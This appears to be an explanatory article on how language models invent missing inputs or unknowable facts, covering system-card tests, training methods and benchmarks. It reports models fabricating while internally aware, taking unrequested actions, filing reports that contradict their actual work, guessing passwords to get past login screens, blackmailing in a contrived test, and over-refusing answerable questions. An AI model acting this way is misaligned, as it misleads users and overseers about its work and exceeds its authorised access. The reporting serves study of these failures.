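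Anthropic has found a different internal sign in Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. Its researchers used a tool that translates internal activity into words, mostly on an early version of the model and on transcripts they had already flagged as concerning. In some transcripts, the model made something up while its internal state represented the material as fabricated. In others, it took a consequential action that the user hadn't requested, while its internal state represented the user as having approved. This resembles a mirage, in which a model describes an image it was never given. Because the transcripts were selected as bad cases, they don't show how common either pattern is.

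### Missing-input tests in system cards

Developers publish their own tests in the *system cards* that accompany new models. For its GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI removed the images from a benchmark about scientific charts. Its older model o3 still answered confidently about 87 percent of the time, while GPT-5 with reasoning did so about 9 percent of the time. Phantom-0 came later and used different pictures, prompts and graders, but the high rates on it suggest that success on charts doesn't carry over to every kind of image.

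In spring 2026, Anthropic tested for *input hallucination*, which hugobowne describes as a model misrepresenting its own context. One set of 500 prompts required a tool that Claude didn't have, and another 500 referred to missing context. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model avoided inventing the tool or the context.

| Model | Absent tool | Missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
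| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |

The models failed on 6 to 15 percent of prompts designed to provoke the error. With 500 prompts in each set, the two-point difference on missing context could easily be due to chance, but the nearly five-point difference on tools is less likely to be.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a different method, in which another model probes Claude in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge model scores the results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 invents or misrepresents files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models. Because the scores depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose, they are useful mainly for comparing models and don't show how often real requests go wrong.

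The same card covers claims about work the model didn't do. A classifier searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that all the compared models shared, it flagged 0.18 percent of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59 percent for the older Opus 4.6. It flags only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

Agents can also act on inputs they have made up. Some of Anthropic's training tasks opened on a login screen but didn't supply a password, and the training rewarded attempts to get past the screen. In a later test with similar screens, every production Claude model tried to guess the login details in every run. The password was a settled fact that somebody else knew, and the right response was to ask for it.

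### What to do when an input is missing

The model should check that the input exists, say what is missing, ask for it, and meanwhile help with whatever doesn't depend on it.

The model has to check the input itself, because a user's mention of a file or image is weak evidence that it is there. Anthropic has reminded Claude in published prompts that a user who mentions an image may have forgotten to upload it. The model can look for an attachment in the message, or list a folder and open the file if it is on a computer. For a command, it can look for the output, and it shouldn't report a result if there is none.

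The reply should describe what the model received and avoid guessing what the user did. If the upload failed, "You didn't attach a photograph" is false, but "I don't see a photograph here" is still true.

| Request | What is missing | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Who won at my polling place?" | The photograph of the results sheet | "I don't see a photograph here, so the upload may have failed. Please try again, or type in the totals and I'll work out the percentages." |
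| "Summarise this contract" | Pages 4 to 20 | "I received only pages 1 to 3 of 20. Here is a summary of those. Could you send the rest?" |
| "Did the tests pass?" | The test run | "I haven't run them yet. I'll do that now." |
| "Use the format we agreed on last week" | The earlier conversation | "I can't see last week's conversation. Could you paste an example? I'll start with a plain table, which is easy to change." |

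A model that helps before it has the missing material should not hide that the material is missing. It can explain how to read a results sheet before the photograph arrives, but if it uses made-up totals as examples, the user may copy them. Blanks or letters are safer.

If an image arrived but may be the wrong one, the model can name an identifying detail, as in "This sheet is from a polling place in Recife." A user who votes in Salvador will notice the mistake, even if the model could not.

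A program that sends X-rays to a model can check whether a file is attached and, if not, stop with an error before the model writes anything. This catches a missing file without causing the needless refusals that come with training, though it doesn't catch a black or wrong image. This check matters most in automated systems, where no user is present to notice the problem and later steps may treat an invented finding as real. A developer could also state the true number of attachments in the prompt. Since a false count of one makes mirages more likely, a true count of zero might make them rarer, but this would need testing.

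### Facts that only people can supply

Suppose a user asks on the morning of December 5, "Did I take my tablet last night?" The answer is settled, but it isn't on any website, and only the user could have seen what happened. The model should say that it can't know, then help the user find out. If a pack held 28 tablets on December 1 and the user takes one every evening, 24 should be left. If there are 25, the user probably missed an evening, though the count doesn't show which one. The model can also explain what to do in either case, or suggest asking a pharmacist before taking another tablet.

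Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either, as when they ask how a cousin voted. If 70 percent of the cousin's town voted for Lula, a model that knows nothing else about the cousin could put the chance that the cousin did too at 70 percent. But "your cousin probably voted for Lula" sounds like a judgment about the cousin, when it is based only on how the town voted. If the user wants the statistic, it is better to present it as a statistic about the town.

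A model should usually accept what users say about their own lives. Someone who mentions moving house yesterday knows whether it happened and has little reason to invent it. The model can use the information as it would use a fact from a document, and should not reply that it "can neither confirm nor deny" the move. Similarly, if the user asks what they had for lunch yesterday and mentioned it earlier in the conversation, the model should answer from what they said.

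The user's word is not enough when a false claim could do serious harm. Whether a manager has approved a large payment is also a private fact, and a user may be mistaken or lying about it. In the September audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of permission it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. An agent about to send the payment should ask to see the approval or have the manager confirm it. While it waits, it can prepare the payment without sending it.

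## Training the behaviour

A developer who wants a model to reason well about settled facts it cannot know can start by changing the system prompt, which takes almost no effort. If that isn't enough, the developer can fine-tune the model on example answers, or have it write its own answers and reward the good ones.

### What a prompt can change

A system prompt can give the model today's date and its training cutoff, and tell it that it may decline to answer, which helped in tests by Xie and colleagues. But a prompt doesn't remove the model's habits, such as Gemini 3's tendency to doubt a correct date or the outdated verb tenses that van Adrichem and colleagues found.

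Prompting also does little for calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the *expected calibration error* of a model trained only to answer correctly. This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers, so a model that always claims to be certain and is right 63 percent of the time has an error of 0.37. Asking the trained model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its error only to 0.34. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether its own answers were true. The share of its wrong answers with confidence above 50 percent fell from 88.5 to 39.7 percent, but the calibration error barely changed, from 0.357 to 0.340.

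The developer also may not control the prompt. Another company can build the model into a product and leave out the date, and the model's behaviour then depends only on the habits it learned in training.

### Teaching a model where its knowledge ends

R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is an early method for fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know". It checks which training questions the model already answers correctly, then trains the model to sound sure about those and unsure about the rest. It doesn't use dates, so it can't teach a model to distinguish a fact it never learned from one that came after its training cutoff.

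*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes that distinction using data on 41 fictional events between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup, a British general election and many natural disasters. Language models drafted the events, and humans corrected about 35 percent of the people, places and other items in them. Real news would have been less useful because newer models have already been trained on it. Changing known facts can contradict other things a model has learned, as when an edit that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania conflicts with what the model has learned about European football. After edits to well-established facts like this one, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 18 percent of related questions correctly.

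Zheng and colleagues first trained each model on news articles that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written about the events. They then used *direct preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The invented world has a cutoff of December 2035. The preferred answer depends on why the model might lack a fact.

| Subject of the question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
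|---|---|---|
| A fact about one of the 41 events | The fact, usually with reasoning | An outdated fact, an invention, a denial or a refusal |
| A detail that no article gives, such as the temperature during a hurricane | What the model knows about the event, and that it lacks this detail | An invented temperature |
| Some other event from 2030 to 2035 | The model has no record of it | An invented account |
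| An event from 2036 or later | It is later than the model's cutoff | An invented account |

Refusing to answer is wrong for the events in the articles, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Some of the rejected answers conclude that a disaster never happened, so the training also discourages denial.

The next table shows the results after training on 542 facts. Abstention is the share of 258 unanswerable questions that the model declined.

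| Model | Accuracy on the new events | Abstention before | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 64.9% | 77.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.1% | 66.7% | 74.8% |

The models learned the new facts better than when they only received facts in the prompt, where average accuracies were 54 to 63 percent. Llama's abstention improved by about six questions, while Olmo became clearly worse at declining.

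In experiments with 150 facts, Llama declined 83 percent of unanswerable questions before training, but only 1.4 percent after training on the articles alone. The full method brought the rate back to 83 percent, although the paper also lists 70 percent for what appears to be the same setup. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 70 questions, so small differences mean little.

The order of the data mattered too. Zheng and colleagues mixed their pairs with general preference data so the models would keep their other skills. When they alternated between the two at every training step, accuracy on the new events reached 89.5 percent, the highest of any order, but the model declined only 2.9 percent of unanswerable questions. When they alternated in blocks of 100 steps, accuracy was 77.9 percent and the model declined 82.9 percent of unanswerable questions. They suspect that the finer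 mixing diluted the examples of abstention. A developer who measured only accuracy on answerable questions would have chosen the order that nearly eliminated abstention.

The study doesn't show whether the models learned the difference between "I have no record of this" and "this is later than my cutoff". Zheng and colleagues report one abstention rate for all the unanswerable questions and don't score the reason given. The instructions for writing the pairs also don't mention a current date. The outcome of a 2036 event is still open in December 2035 and settled by 2037, but the training teaches the models to give the same answer at both times.

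A model that learns to decline one kind of question may not learn to decline others. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) describes training models to answer questions about time-sensitive texts and to abstain when there is no valid answer. A model with only 1.5 billion weights outperformed GPT-4o on this task, but the trained models generalised poorly to other domains.

### Rewarding honest confidence

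For fine-tuning on examples, someone has to decide in advance which questions the model should decline. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Damani and colleagues had a model state a confidence *f* with each answer and scored the result with

reward = *o* − (*f* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier score.

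Suppose a model names Lula as the winner of the runoff, has a 55 percent chance of being right, and states 55 percent confidence. Its reward is 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80 if it is right and −0.55² ≈ −0.30 if it is wrong, which averages to about 0.30. In general, if *p* is the chance of being right and *f* is the stated confidence, the average reward is *p*² − (*f* − *p*)².

| Answer | Chance that it is right | Stated confidence | Average reward |
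|---|---|---|---|
| Lula won | 55% | 55% | 0.30 |
| Lula won | 55% | 95% | 0.14 |
| Bolsonaro won | 45% | 45% | 0.20 |
| An exact vote share | 0.1% | 95% | −0.90 |
| An exact vote share | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

The model's expected reward is highest when it gives the most likely answer and states that answer's true chance of being right. Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence, but the combined reward for that answer is zero.

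Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with accompanying paragraphs. In two thirds of the cases, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They compared their reward with one given only for correct answers.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
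| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests, the error was 0.21, about half the untrained model's but still large.

Guo and colleagues used a reward of 2*f* − *f*² for a right answer and −*f*² for a wrong one. This is the same formula multiplied out, so their experiment is a second test of it. Accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, and the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. In their tests on five benchmarks, fine-tuning on examples of suitable confidence levels lowered accuracy from 24.5 percent to between 21.1 and 22.4, while the reward raised it to 27.4.

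Calibrated confidence can also help a model decide when to search. Guo and colleagues had their trained model look up evidence only when its confidence was low. It searched on 48 percent of questions and answered 41.6 percent exactly right, compared with 28.4 percent for a method that always searched.

The reward doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with it. In the longest, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 91 and 93 percent for 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69 and 81 percent. The researchers had made little effort to tune these runs, so the results show only that success isn't automatic. A possible reason, suggested in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that this kind of training uses only confidence levels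 the model itself produces. If the model never states a confidence of 55 percent, it never receives the higher reward for doing so. Fine-tuning it first on a few examples with varied confidence levels might help.

### A threshold that the user can set

When a model states its confidence, the user still has to decide whether to rely on the answer. Kalai and colleagues wanted the instructions to give a confidence threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors, so that one model could guess freely in a quiz and be careful with a medical question. An early attempt to train this behaviour failed because the model made errors about equally often at every threshold.

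*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the model gives four wrong answers and declines four times. At a threshold of 0.5, an error costs 1 point, so the average is −0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and each wrong answer gets

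(−1 + 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

At a threshold of 0.9, an error costs 9 points, and each wrong answer gets

(−9 + 4.5) / 4.5 = −1

When a group contains only two different rewards, the division cancels the larger penalty, so the increase doesn't train the model to be more careful. If every reward in the group is the same, the model learns nothing from it. The larger penalty could therefore make a difference only in groups with all three outcomes, which were rare.

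He and colleagues left out the division. Because the largest penalties could then dominate training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. Across eight benchmarks, a model with 4 billion weights now declined an average of about 19 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49 percent at 0.9. Its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent.

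That is still short of the 90 percent that the highest threshold required. The shortfall varied widely by subject. The model met every threshold on school mathematics, but on a set of questions about little-known facts, its accuracy was 38 percentage points too low on average. A model can detect errors in its reasoning as it solves a mathematics problem, but it has no such check when it recalls an obscure fact. Events after the cutoff are probably more like the obscure facts, so the good average is weak evidence that the model would do well on them.

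### Swapping bad answers instead of deleting them

A well-calibrated model could still believe that the year is 2024. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports a 2026 experiment on where date disbelief comes from. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by the same interpretability team, had found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from the base model and the fine-tuning on example answers, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had seen that deleting bad examples worked surprisingly badly as a way to remove the traits they cause, and wanted to know why.

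The researchers measured date disbelief with 800 prompts that asked a model to summarise documents dated 2026. Gemini 3 Flash showed date disbelief after fine-tuning on its usual examples, but the open model Olmo 3 did not after fine-tuning on its own. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data, changing only the answers that the model learned from.

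The trained model showed date disbelief when its training answers were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's data. The prompts and the base model were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date disbelief increased steadily with the share from Gemini.

Next, the team separated out the prompts that mention dates, which were roughly 5 to 10 percent of the total.

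| Answers to prompts that mention dates | Answers to all other prompts | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, because the team deleted these prompts | Gemini's | Nearly as strong as with all of Gemini's answers |

Swapping the answers to this small group of prompts could therefore switch the trait on or off, yet deleting the same prompts barely changed it. After the deletion, the model has no examples of how to treat a late date, so it relies on what it learned from everything else. The team thinks date disbelief is consistent with the rest of Gemini's answers, so it "leaks in" when those examples are missing. They don't know whether the model infers a general character from those answers or picks up milder versions of the same behaviour in them. A replacement answer, such as an ordinary summary of a document dated November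 2026, gives the model an example of treating that date as normal.

The same pattern held for a second trait, Gemini's tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Swapping the answers to role-playing prompts switched this behaviour on or off, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Similarly, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that filtering out 60,000 training examples, chosen by a method for finding the cause of a behaviour, didn't reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

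Google DeepMind calls the results preliminary, and they concern one base model. The replacement answers came from a model without the trait, but a developer who uses another model's answers may also pick up its faults. Date disbelief may not be limited to Google's models. A reader who ran some quick tests commented that Google's open Gemma models showed it, but not much more than Qwen3.5-27B did.

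### How new facts erode abstention

Later training can undo a model's habit of declining to answer when it should. Developers often fine-tune models on new facts, such as recent news or a company's records. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended earlier, and it correctly said it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After fine-tuning on an unrelated set of invented facts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy." After a lighter form of fine-tuning, it answered, "Ringo Starr's."

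Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of new facts, one of them real news from 2025, and then asked questions that neither model could answer. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, both models stopped abstaining entirely. With the researchers' version of R-Tuning, abstention rates were still only 0 to 19 percent. The training examples were all questions with definite answers, so the models probably learned to give every question a definite answer.

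SEAT, the method Shen and colleagues propose, has two parts. It freezes most of the weights, chosen at random, to limit how much the model can change. It also makes a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real one, and penalises the model for responding to the copy differently than before training. If the developer teaches a model that Lula won in 2026, the copy names a politician who doesn't exist, and the model should remain as ignorant about that person as before.

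With SEAT, the models learned the new facts almost perfectly and still admitted ignorance on 95 to 100 percent of the unanswerable questions. The next best method, which mixed other data into the training, reached 49 to 81 percent. In one comparison, freezing weights alone gave 81 percent, the invented names alone gave 63 percent, and both together gave 95 percent. The models also recalled 99 percent of the facts they should have known, so they weren't just refusing more often. But SEAT only preserves behaviour the model already has, so if a model denied recent events before the update, SEAT would tend to preserve that denial.

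### When the model declines too much

Training against confabulation can also make a model refuse questions it could answer. Training on blank and wrong images had this effect on image models, and a model rewarded for abstaining from programming tasks abstained from nearly all of them. Zheng and colleagues measured the trade-off on factual questions. As they raised the share of abstention examples in the data from 10 to 50 percent, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by nearly 53 percent, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by 6.2 percent.

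Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model may have the right answer but little reason to trust it. When He and colleagues raised the threshold on hard mathematics problems, the model at first gave far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. At higher thresholds, it also withheld more right answers.

Other refusals are avoidable. Zheng and colleagues also tested methods that put facts about the new events in the prompt. Even with the best method, models declined 44 percent of the questions about an event's consequences. Such a model might tell a user that its information ends in June even though the user has just pasted an article from November. The model may have learned to decline whenever it sees a late date, as it would from training data in which every question about 2026 ends in a refusal.

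### A proposed data recipe

The recipe below is a proposal based on these results, and none of the studies tested it as a whole. Its main idea is to group questions that look alike but need different answers, so that the model can't use a date or a familiar name to decide whether to answer. The examples are for a model with a June 2026 cutoff and no search tool.

| Kind of question | Date in the prompt | Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answers |
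|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | December 5, 2026 | When was Brazil's 2026 runoff due? | "October 25" | "My information ends in June, so I can't know" |
| Unknown | December 5, 2026 | Who won Brazil's 2026 runoff? | "The vote should be over, but I don't have the result" | A name, or "It hasn't taken place yet" |
| Open | September 10, 2026 | Who won Brazil's 2026 runoff? | "Nobody yet, since the first round is on October 4" | A name, or "The vote is over, but I don't have the result" |
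| False premise | December 5, 2026 | Why did Lula lose the 2022 election? | "He won it" | Reasons for the defeat, or "I can't verify that" |
| Unseen premise | December 5, 2026 | What will Lula's re-election mean for interest rates? | "If he won, as you say," followed by an analysis | "He hasn't been re-elected" |

The known and unknown questions share a date and an event, so the model has to consider what it could have learned before June. The unknown and open questions have the same wording and differ only in the date in the prompt. This pair fills the gap in the data of Zheng and colleagues, but it has the least supporting evidence. The year-shifted fine-tuning described earlier changed models' stated year more easily than their tense, so a model might learn these answers and still treat October 2026 as the future elsewhere.

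The unseen premise balances the false one, so that the model doesn't learn to reject everything it hasn't heard of.

A developer could start the set with several hundred events from many fields, since abstention learned in one field may not carry over to another. The dates in the prompts should span at least a year or two after the cutoff, because people will use the model for that long. Before training, the developer can ask the model each question several times to sort the facts it knows from those it doesn't. Some versions of the prompts should offer a search tool, with searching preferred to refusing, and others should leave out a photograph or ask about a private matter.

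The developer should also search the existing fine-tuning data for answers that treat a recent date as fictional, and rewrite them instead of deleting them. Zheng and colleagues' mix of 30 percent questions about taught facts, 20 percent unanswerable questions and 50 percent general data is a reasonable starting point. The abstention examples should come in blocks large enough that the general data doesn't outweigh them.

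Training could then reward calibrated confidence, using questions about events from the months between the model's knowledge cutoff and the training, whose answers are known. Each event should appear only a few times, because if it comes up often, the model will learn the outcome instead of how unsure to be.

When the developer later adds new facts, each batch also needs related questions that the model still can't answer. If an update teaches the model that Lula won the runoff, the same batch could ask who won a local election that the update doesn't cover, with "I don't have that result" as the preferred answer.

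## Testing the behaviour

Asking only about events after the cutoff isn't enough to test whether a model has learned to handle settled facts it can't know, because a model could pass by answering "I don't know" to everything.

### Four kinds of questions

A useful test mixes questions settled before the model's cutoff, questions settled after it, questions still open, and questions about invented events that resemble real ones. The table gives an example of each for a model with a June 2026 cutoff, no search tool and a prompt dated December 5, 2026. The last three columns show how some crude policies would do.

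| Question set | Example | Good answer | Always guess | Always "I don't know" | Deny anything unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled before the cutoff | Who won Brazil's 2022 election? | "Lula" | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Settled after the cutoff | What was the winner's share in Brazil's 2026 runoff? | "The vote should be over, but I don't have the result" | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Still open | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | "Nobody yet" | Fail | Fail | Pass |
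| Invented | Who campaigned for dividing Bahia in the 2023 referendum? | "I know of no such referendum" | Fail | Pass | Pass |

None of these policies passes all four sets. The open questions are the easiest set to leave out, because "I don't have the result" looks like a modest answer to them, but it wrongly implies that a result exists.

The invented events should have dates well before the cutoff. If the Bahia referendum were dated September 2026, the model couldn't distinguish an invented vote from a real one it had missed. A good answer would then be that it has no record of the vote and that its information ends in June.

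The tester has to update the questions for every model because each new cutoff moves some of them to a different set. An event from autumn 2025 falls after Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff but before Claude Fable 5.1's. A tester who reused Haiku 4.5's questions would mark Fable 5.1 down for correct answers and reward it for needless refusals. Open questions also become settled over time, and published questions can end up in training data. Events between a model's reliable cutoff and its training cutoff fit neither of the settled sets, so it is best to leave them out.

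These sets don't cover everything. Decisions about when to search and requests with missing files need tests of their own.

### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

The tester needs to know the model's training cutoff to sort the questions, but neither the published date nor the date the model gives is fully reliable. For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues estimated cutoffs from models' answers to questions about dated events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713, or about seven per week.

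The researchers kept questions that nobody could have answered before the news came out, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They rejected questions that a model could answer from the calendar, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, or from older news. By this standard, "Who won the Brazilian runoff?" is a weak question, because a guess has about an even chance of being right. It would be better to ask for the winner's exact share of the vote. At least one of the researchers' own questions had a similar flaw, because it was about a tennis semi-final with only two possible winners.

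A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the reference answer. Pęzik and colleagues then ordered the scores by event date and used an algorithm called PELT to look for sudden drops. PELT divides the series into stretches, each with its own average. It applies a fixed penalty for every boundary, so it adds one only if that brings the scores much closer to the averages of their stretches.

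Suppose a model's average scores over six weeks are 1.6, 1.5, 1.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.85, and the squared distances from it add up to about 3.1. With a boundary after the third week, each half has its own average, and the squared distances from those averages add up to about 0.01. If the penalty for each boundary is 1, this boundary is worth adding, but a second one isn't because it could reduce the total by at most 0.01.

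As expected, Grok 4's scores were high until late 2024, close to the November 2024 cutoff that its developer, xAI, had declared. Scores for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff given in the paper. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice. They averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. A tester who relied only on its declared cutoff of January 2025 would put many events on which the model scored poorly into the "settled before" set.

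Every model received instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Refusal rates after the last drop still ranged from 13 to 99 percent.

| Model | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% |

A high refusal rate is good only if the model also answers what it knows. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29 percent of the questions about events before February 2023, although its cutoff was almost two years later. A refusal also doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because its developer may have trained it to decline questions about anything after a certain date even though its training data continues past that date. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tracked refusals separately from scores. All these models are from 2025 or earlier,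 so the method is more useful today than the ranking.

### Stale questions and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. It sorts the reasons for declining into six groups, including false premises, missing details and answers that nobody knows. One group, "stale", covers questions whose answers in the training data may be out of date because of recent events.

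The stale questions come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues count one of its questions as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the latest cutoff among their models. Suppose two ministers are in office at the cutoff, and one resigns a month later. The model has the same kind of information about both, but to pass the test it must abstain on the minister who resigned and answer for the one who stayed, which no model can do reliably from memory. It would be fairer to label each question by what the model could have known, and to accept an answer for either minister that states the date it applies to.

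Kirichenko and colleagues' best-known finding comes from comparing two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, with the ordinary chat models they were built on. The reasoning versions abstained 24 percent less on average, even on mathematics and science questions with essential information removed. Their reasoning often included doubts that the final answer omitted. Giving one of the models more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The researchers suggest that rewards for definite correct answers are responsible, which fits the incentive account of Kalai and colleagues.

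The models in the study included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all well behind the models of late 2026, and there seem to be no published scores for the current leaders. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a newer test built from invented terms and events, also found that reasoning models tended to make things up more than others. But GPT-OSS-20B made things up less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. When asked about the dates of invented terms, it gave an answer 31 percent of the time at medium effort and 55 percent at low. More reasoning is not always harmful, and a tester should report the effort setting along with the score.

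### Scoring two models

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions settled before the cutoff and 100 settled after it to two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff: right, wrong, declined | 57, 6, 37 | 82, 12, 6 |
| After the cutoff: right, wrong, declined | 0, 2, 98 | 7, 34, 59 |
| All 200 questions: right, wrong, declined | 57, 8, 135 | 89, 46, 65 |
| Accuracy | 28.5% | 44.5% |
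| Right answers minus wrong ones | 49 | 43 |

Model B ranks first on accuracy. If each error loses one point, which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a confidence threshold of 50 percent, model A scores 49 and model B scores 43. With the nine-point penalty for a threshold of 90 percent, A scores −15 and B scores −325, so a model that declined every question would score zero and beat both. Model A is right on 88 percent of the questions it answers, just below the 90 percent threshold.

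The totals omit the most useful information, which is the separate scores for questions from before and after the cutoff. Before the cutoff, B beats A by 70 points to 51. After the cutoff, A scores −2 and B scores −27. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions, and B would win even with the penalty if fewer than about 43 percent of them came from after the cutoff. Reporting both scores lets developers weight them by how often their users ask each kind of question.

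Model B's seven correct answers about events after the cutoff are lucky guesses. If the tester counts them as errors, B's total falls from 43 to 29.

A six-point lead is also too small to rely on. On a new set of 200 questions, chance alone would typically shift the gap between the models by about 11 points. If the models' rates stayed the same, the tester would need around 2,600 questions for the lead to be twice the typical shift from chance.

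Real models can differ even more in how often they decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the questions and the older o4-mini declined 1 percent.

### What a hallucination rate divides

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a prominent test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. It introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) and publishes three figures for each model. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The *net score* runs from −100 to 100, adding points for right answers, subtracting them for wrong ones and ignoring refusals. The *hallucination rate*, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

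wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate is 8/143, or 6 percent, for model A and 46/111, or 41 percent, for model B.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 percent at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This rate covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model with this rate answers 65 of 100 questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the other 35, or about 21. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2.

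Two other leading models resemble A and B. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68 percent. The remaining figures follow from the definitions, apart from rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
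| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon declines far more often when it doesn't have the correct answer. Fable ranks first on accuracy and Carbon ranks first on net score, as with B and A.

A low hallucination rate on its own shows little, because a model can reach zero by refusing every question. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, 1 percent, but Artificial Analysis ranked this tiny model well below the leaders on its other measures of knowledge. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the avoidance of hallucination 5 percent, so a model that refused every question could still get a third of the points for this test.

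Developers can change this behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which was also slightly more accurate. The rate was 59 percent for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, but that isn't necessarily a step back, because the firm revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

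Hallucination rates can measure very different things. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51 percent that month. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know which questions the developer asked, what it counted as a hallucination and what denominator it used.

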